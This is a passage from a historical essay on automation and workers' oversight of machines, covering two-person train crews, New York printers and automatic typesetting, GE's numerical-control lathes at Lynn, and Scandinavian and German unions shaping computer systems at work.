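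The best-known accidents are also hard to interpret. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the fire killed 47 people. The engineer had parked the train for the night without setting enough hand brakes. A second person might have noticed, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. The 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, increased political pressure for the rule, although three people were on that train. They did help afterwards by uncoupling the locomotives and moving them away from the fire.

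The Association of American Railroads called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary" (Lassen, 2024, *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*). It challenged the rule in court with six railways and the smaller companies' trade association. In August 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The majority held that an agency does not have to wait for a series of rare disasters before acting, provided it explains its reasons. Judge Elizabeth Branch objected that the FRA had essentially the same evidence as in 2019 and had ignored the wages railways would save with smaller crews.

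The ruling leaves the rule in force. Administrations of both parties have supported it, and the engineers' union BLET approved of the Trump administration's defence of it. Railways can still apply for exceptions. PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026) reports that the FRA was taking comments until May on an application from First Coast Railroad.

The majority decided that the regulator had acted reasonably, which is much easier to show than that two people are safer than one. On the evidence so far, the case for keeping the conductor is stronger than the case for keeping the fireman was in 1963, because removing the conductor leaves the engineer alone. It is also stronger because conductors have been the main source of new engineers since 1985, and a railway that stopped employing them would have to train engineers some other way.

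### New York's printers

The printers had their own form of featherbedding, which they called "bogus". Advertisers often sent newspapers advertisements that another shop had already set in type. Under union rules, the newspaper's compositors later set them again, checked and corrected the new type, and melted it down without using it. The rule protected them from losing work to outside shops. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that bogus was not covered by a federal ban on making employers pay for work not performed, because the printers did perform the work.

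Bogus kept compositors in practice, as a simulator might, but they already got plenty of practice from setting real pages. It did more to preserve jobs. The skill it exercised was also about to lose its value, because by the early 1960s punched paper tape could run a Linotype without anyone at the keyboard, and news agencies could send the tape ready-made by wire.

In December 1962 Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, led by Bertram Powers, struck four New York newspapers, and the publishers closed five others. The printers' main demands were about pay, hours and a common expiry date for the newspaper unions' contracts, but they also wanted control over the tape used in automatic typesetting. The strike lasted 114 days. The settlement allowed the papers to use outside tape for limited purposes such as stock tables, without dismissing printers. The union was strong enough to hold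 back automatic typesetting in the city for about another decade.

Despite the union's victory, only three of the seven large Manhattan dailies were left by 1967. The newspapers had been losing readers and advertisers to television and the suburbs, so the strike was only one of the causes. The union now had fewer employers to bargain with, and publishers elsewhere were installing computers that could set type photographically.

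In 1974 Local 6 signed an eleven-year contract with the *Times* and the *Daily News*. It guaranteed about 1,800 printers work until they retired and let the publishers automate the composing room as they liked. The publishers could offer printers money to leave early and did not have to replace those who left. The *Times* set its last pages in metal in July 1978. Many of its Linotype operators retrained to paste up columns of photographic type, a job that computers later took over.

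### Who checked the text

At a hot-metal newspaper, several people read a story after the editors had finished. The Linotype operator read it while retyping it, proofreaders compared the printed proof with the original, and the printers who assembled the page sometimes caught a bad line. Most of these checks were meant to catch mistakes that typesetting had introduced.

With the new systems, reporters typed their stories into a computer, editors corrected them on a screen, and the machine set the approved text. Operators no longer retyped the stories, which removed a source of errors, and newspapers cut their proofreading staff. But the operators and proofreaders had also noticed misspelt names and sentences that made no sense. Copy editors took over this work, and they now also had to enter typesetting instructions and check for words that the computer had divided in the wrong place.

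Checking did not necessarily get worse as soon as printers stopped doing it. Starr Randall, writing in *Journalism Quarterly* in 1979, found fewer errors in a newspaper after it changed to electronic editing. But a before-and-after comparison at one paper cannot separate the effect of the machine from that of the staff who used it. It also does not cover the later period, when publishers cut the number of copy editors too.

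Copy editors had the skill to judge a sentence and the authority to change it, often more of both than a printer had. Even so, the newspapers lost a reading by someone who had not worked on the story. The 1974 contract guaranteed printers work but left the publisher to decide whether anyone would read the page again.

### What a job guarantee protects

The 1937 agreement protected a post, so the railway had to replace a fireman who left, whereas the 1974 contract protected particular people, and each job could end when its holder retired. West Coast dockworkers had accepted a similar exchange in 1960, when employers paid into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings in return for more freedom to change how the work was done. A buyout eliminates jobs faster than waiting for workers to retire, but it tends to appeal most to those near retirement, who often know the most about what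 to do when something goes wrong.

These agreements kept the printers employed while their skill with metal type largely lapsed, but by then there was almost nothing left for that skill to oversee. The publishers needed people who could spot a bad page, not someone who could take over from the computer with a Linotype. Editors could spot bad pages if they had enough time.

The railways fit the conclusion less well. Guaranteeing firemen a post that seemed useless preserved a supply of future engineers. The 1963 award treated long-serving firemen fairly generously but removed the people who would have followed them. The 1972 training agreement did the most for competence because it specified what trainees would practise and who would supervise them.

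A defender of the New York printers would say that it is unfair to judge their contract by its effect on oversight. The printers had spent years learning a trade on the understanding that it would support them, and the publishers expected to save a great deal by abolishing it. It was legitimate to ask for income security in return. Local 6 represented its members rather than newspaper readers, and it had no duty to train people for jobs that its members would never hold. A guarantee may even help a changeover, since workers who are sure of their pay have less reason to withhold what they know.

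This is a good answer to the charge of featherbedding, but someone else still has to make sure that operators are competent. In January 1987 three Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died. The two crew members in the cab had both been smoking marijuana. Congress responded the following year by ordering the FRA to set up a system for licensing or certifying engineers, so that railways would have to test engineers' competence.

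## Machine tools from 1946: who writes the program

The firemen and the printers bargained over who would keep a post after a machine had taken over its main task. In metalworking, the machinist usually stayed beside the machine, and the argument was about who would program it. This matters for oversight because someone who has worked out how to make a part can more easily tell when the machine is making it wrongly.

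A machinist works from a drawing to cut metal parts on a lathe, a drill or a milling machine. The machinist decides the order of the cuts, picks the tools, clamps the metal, and sets the speed (how fast the tool or the part spins) and the feed (how fast the tool advances through the metal). During the cut the machinist watches, listens and measures, because cutting edges wear down, some castings are rougher or harder than others, and metal that flexed under the clamps springs back when they come off. An error of half a thousandth of an inch can ruin a part.

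### Two ways to make the tape

By the 1940s engineers wanted a machine tool that could switch from one part to another with a change of tape. In record-playback, a machinist makes the first part by hand while a recorder stores the machine's movements, and the machine then repeats them. In numerical control (NC), a programmer works from the drawing, calculates where the tool must go at each step, and writes coded instructions for a control unit to carry out. The programmer may sit in an office and never touch the machine. In his history *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, Noble (2011) likened record-playback to a piano roll made from a pianist's performance, and NC to the Jacquard loom, whose punched cards came from a pattern drawn on graph paper.

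Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. Their machine repeated recorded movements to within a thousandth of an inch. It needed no computer or programmers, and the same equipment could record and play back.

The designers of both methods wanted to save skilled labour. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". One such machinist could make the tape, and lower-paid operators could load and unload the machines that replayed it. Most designers also assumed that nobody would need to intervene once the tape was right, although a worn tool could spoil a part under either method.

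Even so, a factory with record-playback would have needed someone who could make each new part by hand. That would have kept a few machinists in practice and given managers a reason to train their successors, whereas managers with NC could hope to do without machinists. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied automatic machines there in 1968 and found that machinists kept control of the work, and their old rate of pay, only where they programmed by hand in some way. But he found just six record-playback machines in use, so his findings are weak evidence of what would have happened if the method had spread.

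### Why numerical control won

The US Air Force paid for much of the development of numerical control (NC). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built an NC milling machine under an Air Force contract and demonstrated it in 1952. The Air Force later bought machines in bulk for aircraft manufacturers, which were installing the first of them by the summer of 1958. MIT's engineers reported that a full-time operator would "contribute nothing to the metal-cutting operation". They still wanted someone to watch the machine, but thought a junior machinist would be enough.

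Noble argued that managers also preferred NC because it took control away from the shop floor. In January 1946 a strike closed every GE plant in the country for the first time, and in March the company conceded a pay rise of 18½ cents an hour. Lemuel Boulware, who took over its labour relations, reportedly told managers that employees had come to think "they were in the driver's seat" and that this had to be reversed. GE then sped up work in the Schenectady shops while Holmes and Peaslee were developing their machine there.

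GE's engineers later told Noble that customers and managers disliked depending on a machinist to make the tape. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, said, "With record-playback, the control of the machine remains with the machinist." He added that NC gave that control to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Bethlehem Steel had already asked GE for an automatic grinding machine because its operators were deciding how many steel rolls to finish in a day.

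These remarks are good evidence that managers liked NC for the control it gave them, but they do not resolve Adler's objection that Noble never showed control mattered more to managers than technical performance. Some of the remarks date from about thirty years afterwards, and the same people also recalled more ordinary problems. GE had not finished developing its system. Visitors thought that equipment with about two hundred electronic tubes was too complicated for a shop floor. If the machinist used a template to guide the tool, the recording reproduced any errors in the template. Record-playback could also repeat only what a person could do by hand, and the Air Force was beginning to want parts that nobody could make by hand.

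Noble replied that machinists could already make more than 90 percent of what the metalworking industry needed. He also pointed out that GE dealt only with machine-tool builders, so the small shops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it. Both points suggest that GE gave up on a useful machine too early, but it could have done that without planning to weaken its workers.

The link with the 1946 strike is even weaker. GE never told the union about the project, so the machinists had no chance to ask for one method over the other. Their success in the strike may have made office programming more attractive to managers, in which case resistance hastened a technology that reduced the machinists' authority. Noble cannot show what GE would have chosen without the strike.

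### Noble's critics

Noble's larger claim was that managers used NC to take the skill out of machining. Studies supported his account of what managers intended. Earl Lundgren visited seven Midwestern shops in the late 1960s and found that management in all of them wanted to move as much planning as possible from the shop floor to the office. In 1978, MIT researchers who had surveyed two dozen firms reported "a definite thrust toward deskilling" of NC operators, here meaning the redesign of their jobs.

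James Fallows, who reviewed the book in 1984, admired the history but was not persuaded that NC, or automation in general, almost inevitably deskills workers. B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems in Ann Arbor, Michigan, argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that December that Noble had looked at the wrong firms. Aircraft manufacturers separated programming from cutting, but Kuttner thought that about 90 percent of NC machines were in job shops, which make small batches of parts to order and mostly have fewer than fifty employees. Kuttner had never seen a job shop change to NC successfully unless an experienced machinist was in charge of the change. Kuttner called this "the opposite of deskilling", because the machinist now planned the cuts as well as making them.

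Fallows doubted the figures. A 1983 inventory by the trade magazine *American Machinist* showed that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the NC equipment. But it also showed that the smallest firms' share was growing, and Fallows accepted that Kuttner's description might become more typical as that continued.

A company that buys NC still has to decide who will write the programs, a choice that is easy to miss in Noble's comparison of the two machines. Many of the programs were simple. At the Torrin Company in Connecticut, supervisors first told researchers that operators could not understand the programming language. When the researchers said they had seen operators reading the tapes to check for mistakes, the supervisors conceded that they did not want "people on the floor making programs".

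### What operators did anyway

Some managers expected very little of the operator. One at TRW in Cleveland said that once the tape was in and the feed control locked, "the operator is helpless". The feed control was a dial that let the operator run the cut slower or faster than the tape specified. A machinist at Boeing thought every part would be scrap without the dial, because each machine had its own quirks, which the operators had learned.

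John Glavin ran a $300,000 boring mill at a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania and described the work to his union's newspaper in 1967. Once, his tape skipped a step, going from position 39 to 41. He was supposed to report this to the programmer and wait perhaps two hours for a new tape, but he put the missing step in by hand. Another time, the programmer had programmed the table to move sideways while a drill was still seven inches deep in the metal. The drill flew fifty feet down the shop and knocked off a helper's hat. Glavin decided to learn to read the tapes, which operators supposedly did not need to do. A punch press installer saw another operator correct a tape with a hand punch, filling the wrong holes with scraps of paper from the bin.

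These operators were present and skilled, but they got some of their information unofficially and often had no clear authority to act on it. Their employers benefited from oversight that was not in their job description. Some employers came to recognise this and raised the pay of NC operators, in certain cases "under the table" to keep the official rate unchanged.

Managers had reason to distrust the feed control. An operator could use it to save a part or to slow down the whole shift, and managers in an office could hardly tell the difference. Noble found that in some factories managers had the machines programmed to run too fast because they expected operators to slow them down. This was a poor arrangement for oversight, since a new operator who trusted the tape would damage the work.

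### The Lynn Pilot Program

GE and workers at its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, had this argument for more than a decade. In 1963 the plant's automatic lathe operators, members of Local 201 of the International Union of Electrical Workers, asked for the same pay as workers on ordinary lathes, saying they had to diagnose faults and depart from the planned instructions. GE answered that the tape controlling the lathes had reduced the skill required. After a week-long walkout in 1964, the whole plant struck for 28 days starting in January 1965, and the operators won the higher rate.

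The strike settled what GE would pay the operators but did not change what they were allowed to do. Managers judged the machines by "tape time", the share of working time they ran under tape control, and set a target of 80 percent. Stopping a machine to correct for a worn tool lowered the figure, but letting it run might ruin the part. Workers told their supervisors that if GE treated them like button-pushers, they would work like button-pushers, and many stopped reporting faults or preventing collisions. By 1968, the section with the most advanced machines had the most scrap and the lowest productivity in the plant.

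That year a team of managers concluded that the main problem was how they had designed the operators' jobs. They proposed an experiment, the Pilot Program, which began in the autumn with seven lathes, 21 operators, three leaders and no foreman. Operators received a 10 percent bonus and took on inspection, minor maintenance and the correction of faulty tapes, working with the programmers. Shifts overlapped by 18 minutes so that one crew could tell the next what had gone wrong. Local 201 agreed mainly for the bonus, because GE was abolishing piecework elsewhere in the building and some members stood to lose money.

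In the autumn of 1969 a national strike stopped the experiment for 101 days, and supervisors ran the machines. The returning workers found a quarter of a million dollars' worth of parts that needed to be redone. The strike had removed the experienced workers while leaving the machines and tapes unchanged, a kind of test that is missing for the Lancashire spinners. The test was rough, because the supervisors were new to the work and may have been short-handed, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tape contained all the necessary skill.

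From June 1970 the operators also scheduled their own work and could refuse badly made parts from the department that did the rough cutting. Noble reports that output rose and losses fell. The program's manager, Austin De Groat, calculated a net saving of $190,000, and in 1971 GE extended the program to about sixty people. R. D. Grimes, a General Motors executive who visited in 1972, saw less scrap and no grievances. He also noted that GE could not prove any saving, because nobody had established a baseline.

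The missing baseline helped to end the program. In July 1972 GE told the union that it saw no improvement in quality, labour cost or machine use. It still measured use by tape time, which penalised some of the interventions the program was meant to encourage. The union had no figures of its own. By 1974 one manager put the program's cost at $800,000 a year and thought the benefits were slight.

Control was also an issue. In a memorandum of May 1971, Don Sorenson of GE's head office asked what would follow from "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant". The union wanted a permanent higher rate and the program extended to the rest of the building. GE's managers worried about the effect on pay throughout the company. The managers brought back the foremen in 1974 and ended the program in April 1975, with the bonuses to be phased out by 1979.

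Noble believed that the program had paid for itself and that GE closed it to protect managers' authority. The memorandum and the talks with the union support his claim about authority. Neither side had good enough figures to settle whether the program paid for itself, and part of the gain may have come from the bonus or from the attention the group received. The operators also complained about services. GE provided only one planner on each late shift and taught the operators the basics of NC, but not how to write or edit programs.

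During the closing weeks, an operator found a problem in a tape and told the foreman that using it might ruin the parts. The foreman told him to cut them anyway. The operator was present and had the skill to catch the problem but, like the other operators, he had lost the authority to stop the job.

### The 1984 case studies

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, looked at the same questions at seven small metalworking shops in New England, a Midwestern tractor manufacturer, a West Coast aircraft manufacturer and a car assembly plant in the East. Two researchers spent three to eight days at each large company and one day at each small shop. The interviewees were few and not randomly chosen, and OTA had picked companies that were ahead of others in using automation. *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* is therefore useful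 for seeing how the work was organised, but not for estimating how common each arrangement was.

The small shops, with 10 to 200 employees, were the kind of firm Kuttner had in mind, but they only partly fit the description. All the owners said NC let them manage with less-skilled workers. One recalled spending half his life on his hands and knees begging skilled people to stay. The owners had generally given the planning to a programmer, and experienced machinists disliked NC unless they took part in the programming. Yet most owners still thought a highly skilled operator was valuable.

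By this time many machines had a computer attached, an arrangement called computer numerical control (CNC), which let an operator change a program or write a new one at the machine. OTA concluded that it would be technically feasible for operators to write most programs, have more say over editing, and spend time in the programming department. It had seen each of these on a small scale in at least one of the seven shops. Operators could not as feasibly write long, complicated programs, which needed hours of concentration away from the noise of the shop. Owners were also concerned that, beyond a certain point, giving operators more freedom would reduce their own control.

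At the aircraft manufacturer, programmers made most decisions, but the operator could still change speeds and feeds. The machinists complained that they did not know enough about what their machines could do. One compared it to moving a pilot from a DC-3 to a 747 and telling him that it was an airplane too. The company offered classes after work, but the operators said these did not cover the particular machines they ran.

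Most managers and machinists in the small shops believed people should learn on ordinary machines before using NC. OTA recommended that operators also go back to ordinary machines from time to time, mainly for more variety and challenge. This would also have slowed skill decay, much like the hands-on control that Bainbridge recommended.

In the car plant, robots had taken over much of the welding. Repair workers maintained and programmed the robots, and had replaced production workers as the people best able to correct the machines. The repair workers' jobs had become broader and more interesting, but the remaining production workers had to keep up with a line whose pace they could not change. At the tractor factory, the designers of a linked group of machines had tried to leave the operators little to do. The operators were bored until something failed, and then they were under pressure.

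OTA found no single effect of automation on skill. A companion chapter, *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, warned that in many of these workplaces, companies might assume that "the computer knows best" and undervalue what people had learned from experience. An operator's right to edit a program is of little use if the company treats every change as a mistake.

### Job classifications and the union plant

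Maryellen Kelley used a 1987 national survey of metalworking plants to try to find out whether unions helped operators get access to programming, which case studies cannot show. In *Unionization and Job Design under Programmable Automation* (1989) and *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), she examined which plants made programming part of the operator's job. Operators in union plants were less likely to have that responsibility, and so were operators in large organisations.

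Unions had complained for years that programming was leaving the shop floor. In 1960 General Motors gave the simple programming for a new NC drill in Detroit to an engineer outside the union's bargaining unit, and the United Auto Workers filed a grievance. But the usual form of American job control worked against such claims. Job classifications listed the tasks in each job and set its rate of pay, so once programming was in another classification, an operator who edited a tape was doing someone else's work.

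Lynn shows how this could happen. The planners there belonged to a different union, and Local 201 itself insisted at the start of the Pilot Program that its members should not cross into other classifications. Employers also had a reason to keep programming separate from operating. A supervisor at Hamilton Standard in Connecticut said the company would have to pay operators more if they did the programming. Seniority could add to the difficulty. During a layoff, longer-serving workers could displace newer ones on the NC lathes, and GE argued that with so much turnover it was not worth training everyone thoroughly.

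Operators might not have been programming even without a union. Cincinnati Milacron had no union, and it used NC to cut direct labour by 20 to 25 percent. Unions were also more common in large plants, which were more likely to have a separate programming office. Kelley used statistical models to separate the effects of unions and plant size, but a survey at one date cannot show whether a union created the division between operating and programming or inherited it. Job titles also don't record everything operators did, as Glavin's repairs to his tape suggest. The finding is still a warning to unions that a rule protecting each member's tasks can stop members from learning the task that matters most on the next machine. Some Norwegian operators were editing programs in the 1970s, after their unions had bargained over the technology itself.

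### What the employment figures leave out

*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) is the largest study of the whole period, and it covers jobs in American industries from about 1970 to 2010. The researchers had no continuous record of how many computerised tools each industry owned, so they estimated its exposure to CNC from the mix of tools it had used in 1958 and how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exporters switched each type of tool to computer control. Aircraft makers were more exposed than car makers because they relied on boring and milling machines, which changed early.

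In a 2024 revision of the paper, an industry with ten percentage points more exposure had about 9 percent higher labour productivity and about 11 percent fewer production workers. The final version appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. *When computers took over the factory floor* (McEwen 2025), a summary from Case Western Reserve University, gives its results as 7 percent higher productivity and 12 percent fewer production jobs. These figures estimate the effect of greater exposure, so they do not mean that CNC eliminated 12 percent of the country's production jobs. In the areas most affected, other manufacturing, retail and wholesale businesses hired enough people to offset the jobs lost in metalworking.

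Non-union workers bore most of the losses. Boustan and colleagues suggest that unionised firms may have bought the machines more slowly, or bought them just as fast but reduced their workforce more gradually. The difference matters for oversight. In the first case, workers may just have kept using the old machines for longer. In the second, experienced machinists were still in the factory when the new machines arrived and could have helped to correct them if the company let them.

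Employment data cannot show whether operators kept the ability to oversee the machines. Two factories could each reduce their production workforce from 100 to 88, with one teaching the remaining operators to edit programs and the other locking the feed controls. Employment of college graduates rose in the industries more exposed to CNC, but this is no better a measure of operators' ability to oversee the machines than Adler's figures on schooling.

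Earlier studies inside factories reached different conclusions about skill. Boustan and colleagues cite one study in which plants with CNC required more skill from newly hired operators, and another in which machine shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders. Both could be right about the plants they examined. To measure oversight capacity, a researcher would also need to know who could spot a bad program on the night shift, and whether that person was allowed to change it before the programmers arrived in the morning.

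## Norway, Sweden and West Germany, 1970 to 1990: unions that bargained over design

Three years after GE ended the Pilot Program at Lynn, operators at a Norwegian factory that used the same types of machine were correcting programs as a normal part of the job. Their union had spent much of the decade trying to influence which computer systems employers installed and how people worked with them. Unions in Sweden and West Germany tried the same, with mixed results.

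### The Iron and Metal project

By the end of the 1960s, local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union were asking for advice about the numerically controlled machines arriving in their factories, but nobody in the union was sure how they would affect members. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center who also lectured at the trade unions' college, thought workers should know enough about such systems to influence them. In 1970 the union's congress resolved to oppose systems that treated people as a "mechanical and programmable production factor", and to carry out its own studies where managers would not cooperate. The union then applied for public research money at Nygaard's suggestion.

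Elgsaas, who had sat on the project's steering committee, recounts with Hegna in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (2009) that the committee handling the application met in the offices of the employers' association. The association tried to move the project to a technical college where the association felt more comfortable. The union refused, and work began at the Computing Center in January 1971. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major research project in Norway that a union had run without employers taking part.

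At first the researchers wrote ordinary reports on planning systems, until Nygaard realised that shop stewards might never read them. That autumn the project redefined a "result" as something the union did, nationally or in a factory, to gain more influence over the systems its members worked with. The researchers wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing. From the summer of 1972, union branches at four factories ran their own studies with help from outside experts. The branch at the Kongsberg weapons factory evaluated a new control system, and the one at a bicycle factory examined plans for a new production building. By the spring of 1973 about 120 people had helped produce the project's reports.

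The first agreement came the following year at Viking-Askim, where managers wanted a computer system to control tyre production. The union branch asked Nygaard for help and won the right to be informed about data systems and to take part in their design, introduction and use. In 1975 the national confederations of unions and employers agreed on a similar framework, and the government signed one with the public-sector unions. Unions could now elect "data stewards", who were to have access to all program and hardware documentation (Pruijt 1996, *The Fight Against Taylorism in Europe*).

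The Working Environment Act of 1977 extended these rights to every enterprise in Norway and to all planning and control systems, computerized or not. Employers had to tell workers about such systems and any planned changes, train them, and let them take part in the design. OTA noted that the act also required efforts to avoid repetitive work and work paced by a machine or conveyor.

Elgsaas and Hegna regard the act's provisions on control systems as a direct result of the Iron and Metal project. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, instead trace them to experiments that unions and employers had run together since the 1960s. Both may have contributed, and the governing Labour Party had close ties to the unions. The clause on control systems did not say who should write a program or correct it at the machine, so each factory still had to settle that for itself.

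### Editing programs at Kongsberg

Kongsberg was a state-owned weapons factory that also made aircraft parts and turbines. It had roughly as many employees as GE's plant at Lynn and a similar mix of military and commercial customers. David Noble visited in October 1978 and described the work in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble 1979).

All the operators had training in NC programming and used it routinely. They changed the order of the cuts, added or removed steps, and sometimes restructured a whole program. This gave them regular practice in the skill they would need when a program was wrong.

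Operators also had the authority to change a program at once, using their own judgement of safety, quality, efficiency and convenience. Once an operator had finished the batch and was satisfied with the program, he pressed a button to make a corrected tape, which a programmer approved before it went into the permanent library. The operator could thus save the part he was working on, and a second person checked the change before anyone else relied on it. One programmer told Noble that he did not mind the changes because "the operator knows best". Like most of his colleagues, he had trained as a programmer while still working as a machine operator.

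Operators could read the program and compare it with what the tool was doing, while the data steward, a former assembly worker, knew about systems that managers were planning to install. The union assigned another man to make sure the steward did not become a technician out of touch with the shop floor. A steward could object in advance to a system that would prevent an operator from stopping a drill that was about to break, but could not help the operator at that moment.

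The union's rights protected staffing least. They covered information, training and participation, but unlike the American firemen's agreements, they did not fix the number of people at a machine. Operators were presumably still there because the machines needed them. If a later machine had run unattended, the right to help design it would not have guaranteed anyone a job at it.

The steward also looked for features that would let managers measure individual performance. According to Noble, every new system had them. Removing them protected operators from a measure like GE's "tape time", which had discouraged corrections at Lynn, but it also left the factory with less data for judging whether the operators' corrections were good.

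Kongsberg met all four conditions of oversight, though the evidence is one visit by Noble, a historian who sympathised with the union. He reported that a programming fault on a late shift at Lynn could stop a machine until morning, because operators were not allowed to fix it, but he gave no figures for scrap or lost hours at Kongsberg for comparison. He called Kongsberg's arrangement unusual even for Norway. He thought the union's project was the main reason for it, but also mentioned the strength of the local branch, the close-knit town and the factory's importance to the state. Other Norwegian factories were covered by the same act and could use the same national agreement, so the act and the agreement alone cannot explain what happened at Kongsberg.

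### Swedish unions and the systems they opposed

In Sweden, the Co-determination Act of 1976 required employers to negotiate with the unions before making major changes. More than 90 percent of Swedish workers belonged to a union. Researchers inspired by the Norwegian project had already begun working with union branches in a project called DEMOS, and they studied a railway repair shop, among other workplaces.

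Managers there wanted a computer system that would give repair workers detailed instructions. For one job, it would have told them to fetch certain tools, crawl into position, remove six bolts one at a time, and finish in a set number of minutes. The workers wanted to develop their existing groups, which organised their own work, and they got their way. Pruijt describes a similar dispute at the airline SAS, where managers planned an expert system, a program that would apply rules to guide aircraft maintenance. After the union objected, SAS installed a database that mechanics could consult, but they still made the diagnosis themselves.

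These workers kept practising the judgement they would need if the computer was wrong. But unions can more easily stop a doubtful system than one that clearly saves money. Expert systems were experimental in the 1980s, and SAS might have abandoned this one anyway. The railway managers may also have noticed that the workers' alternative was more efficient.

At a dairy that opened in Malmö in 1984, three unions helped to plan the building and the work. Operators regulated the fat content of the milk by hand, with three screws, and were still doing so eight years later. The manager told Pruijt that an automatic regulator would cost 500,000 kronor and save no milk fat. He also said that operators with no reason to leave the control room would be less likely to notice leaks. The manual task brought operators close enough to the equipment to see what was going wrong, although the manager had no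 policy of preserving skill. The unions had also wanted self-managing teams, but he rejected them as too slow.

The clearest Swedish parallel to Kongsberg was the Pullmax machine-tool factory at Ursviken, where the union became involved in technical change in 1980. Operators there reportedly did all the CNC programming and planned a week's orders themselves.

### UTOPIA's page on a screen

By 1980 some union researchers had concluded that workers could not get much of what they wanted by negotiating over existing systems, because the design of the equipment already ruled it out. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, whose members faced the same loss of work as New York's printers, joined researchers in Sweden and Denmark to design an alternative. They called the project UTOPIA, from the Swedish for training, technology and products from the perspective of skilled work. It began in 1981 and involved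 about 15 people, according to *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2005).

The group concentrated on page make-up, the work of arranging text and pictures on a newspaper page. On some existing systems, the operator typed coordinates for boxes and the computer fitted the text into them. UTOPIA's designers wanted graphic workers to move the material around on a realistic image of the page and judge the result by eye. Because screens were too small and coarse to show a whole page clearly, the designers created a software "lens" to magnify parts of it. They also added image-editing functions to the scanner so scanning would be skilled work too.

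The researchers first tried to describe the system in formal diagrams, but the printers found these too abstract. So the group built mock-ups, including wooden mice and a cardboard laser printer, and used slides and paper drawings to imitate the screen. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who took part, recall in *Co-operative Design* that printers could work out what they needed by doing page make-up on this equipment. A printer can easily overlook a missing function in a written specification but will notice it when trying to crop a photograph.

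Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher and computer supplier, was spending about $10 million to develop a page make-up system and adopted many of the UTOPIA group's recommendations. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* ran a pilot of the image system in real production, but its managers refused to include an experiment in work organisation in a planned test of page make-up, mainly because journalists and graphic workers were disputing who should do which tasks. Liber ran short of capital, cheaper workstations made its central minicomputer obsolete, and the page make-up system never reached the market, although the scanner did. Pelle Ehn, who led UTOPIA, estimated that even early versions of the American program PageMaker had 80 percent of the functions his group had wanted.

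PageMaker's success suggests that UTOPIA's ideas about what made a good tool were right. But anyone could buy PageMaker and use it without being a trained typographer. The union could influence the design of the software but could not decide who used it.

The UTOPIA project's list of requirements, published in 1983, was more useful because local unions could use it in negotiations. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers had kept their occupations considerably more in Sweden than in English-speaking countries. That may be due more to the strength of Swedish unions than to UTOPIA, whose participants later concluded that the work itself "did not really become more 'rewarding'".

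Bjerknes and Bratteteig raise a different objection, arguing that UTOPIA supported the printers at the expense of women and unskilled men. The typists who keyed in journalists' copy were mostly women, and they had their own stake in the new technology. Like the craft rules in spinning and typesetting, the project started from one group's knowledge, and others who could have learned the work had less say.

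### West German works councils

West German workers had another way to influence technology, through the works council that employees elected in their plant. Managers had to negotiate major decisions with the council. The councils were legally separate from the unions, though union members usually led them. From 1974 the government also spent about 100 million marks a year on experiments in better job design, and the companies paid half the cost of their projects.

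OTA questioned how much ordinary employees could influence the works councils, and an experiment at Volkswagen in the early 1970s partly supports this doubt. Teams there assembled complete engines and planned their own work a week ahead. Members liked the arrangement, but the works council objected that it gave them too much autonomy. The metalworkers' union IG Metall then opposed such teams, partly because they competed with the councils and partly because it feared that weaker workers would be pushed out. Representatives who wanted workers to have a say could still resist giving individual workers more authority.

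In machining, the employees' representatives and skilled operators more often wanted the same thing. During the 1980s German engineers developed workshop-oriented programming, in which the machinist describes the shape of the part on a screen at the machine and the control works out the coded instructions. This removed much of the calculation that had given managers a reason to put programming in an office. The works council at a Volkswagen machine-tool factory became involved in 1985, after builders had laid the foundations for the machines, but it still persuaded the company to move towards programming on the shop floor.

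Access to a system did not ensure that workers would use it. At another German firm, the Rietbergwerke, a new information system let every worker look up production data. When Pruijt visited several years later, welders were still asking someone for the data because they found that easier. Their work had never given them a reason to practise finding the information they had a right to see.

### How far the agreements reached

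Kongsberg and Pullmax are famous because they were unusual. In a survey cited by Pruijt, only 10 to 15 percent of Norwegian union members saw a clear union influence over the introduction and use of new technology. A more recent survey of Norwegian union representatives, reported by Eurofound, found that many rights in collective agreements went unused locally. Neither survey shows how often data stewards challenged a system, but both suggest that the right to do so often changed little.

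Pruijt found several reasons for this. Managers usually made the important choices before the union heard about them. Stewards often knew less about the technology than the people they were negotiating with. Job quality is also harder to bargain over than pay, because a phrase such as "meaningful participation" has no obvious test.

He found sixteen initiatives by unions and works councils in five countries that aimed to keep or restore skill and autonomy, and half of them affected the design of jobs. That is a fairly good result, but very few places tried, and a search like his is more likely to find successes than failures. About 80 percent of these initiatives included an attempt to prevent further deskilling, compared with 8.4 percent of the projects that managers had started or agreed to. Managers who supported better jobs were generally trying to improve existing ones, so without a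 union there was often nobody to object when a new system threatened to remove skill.

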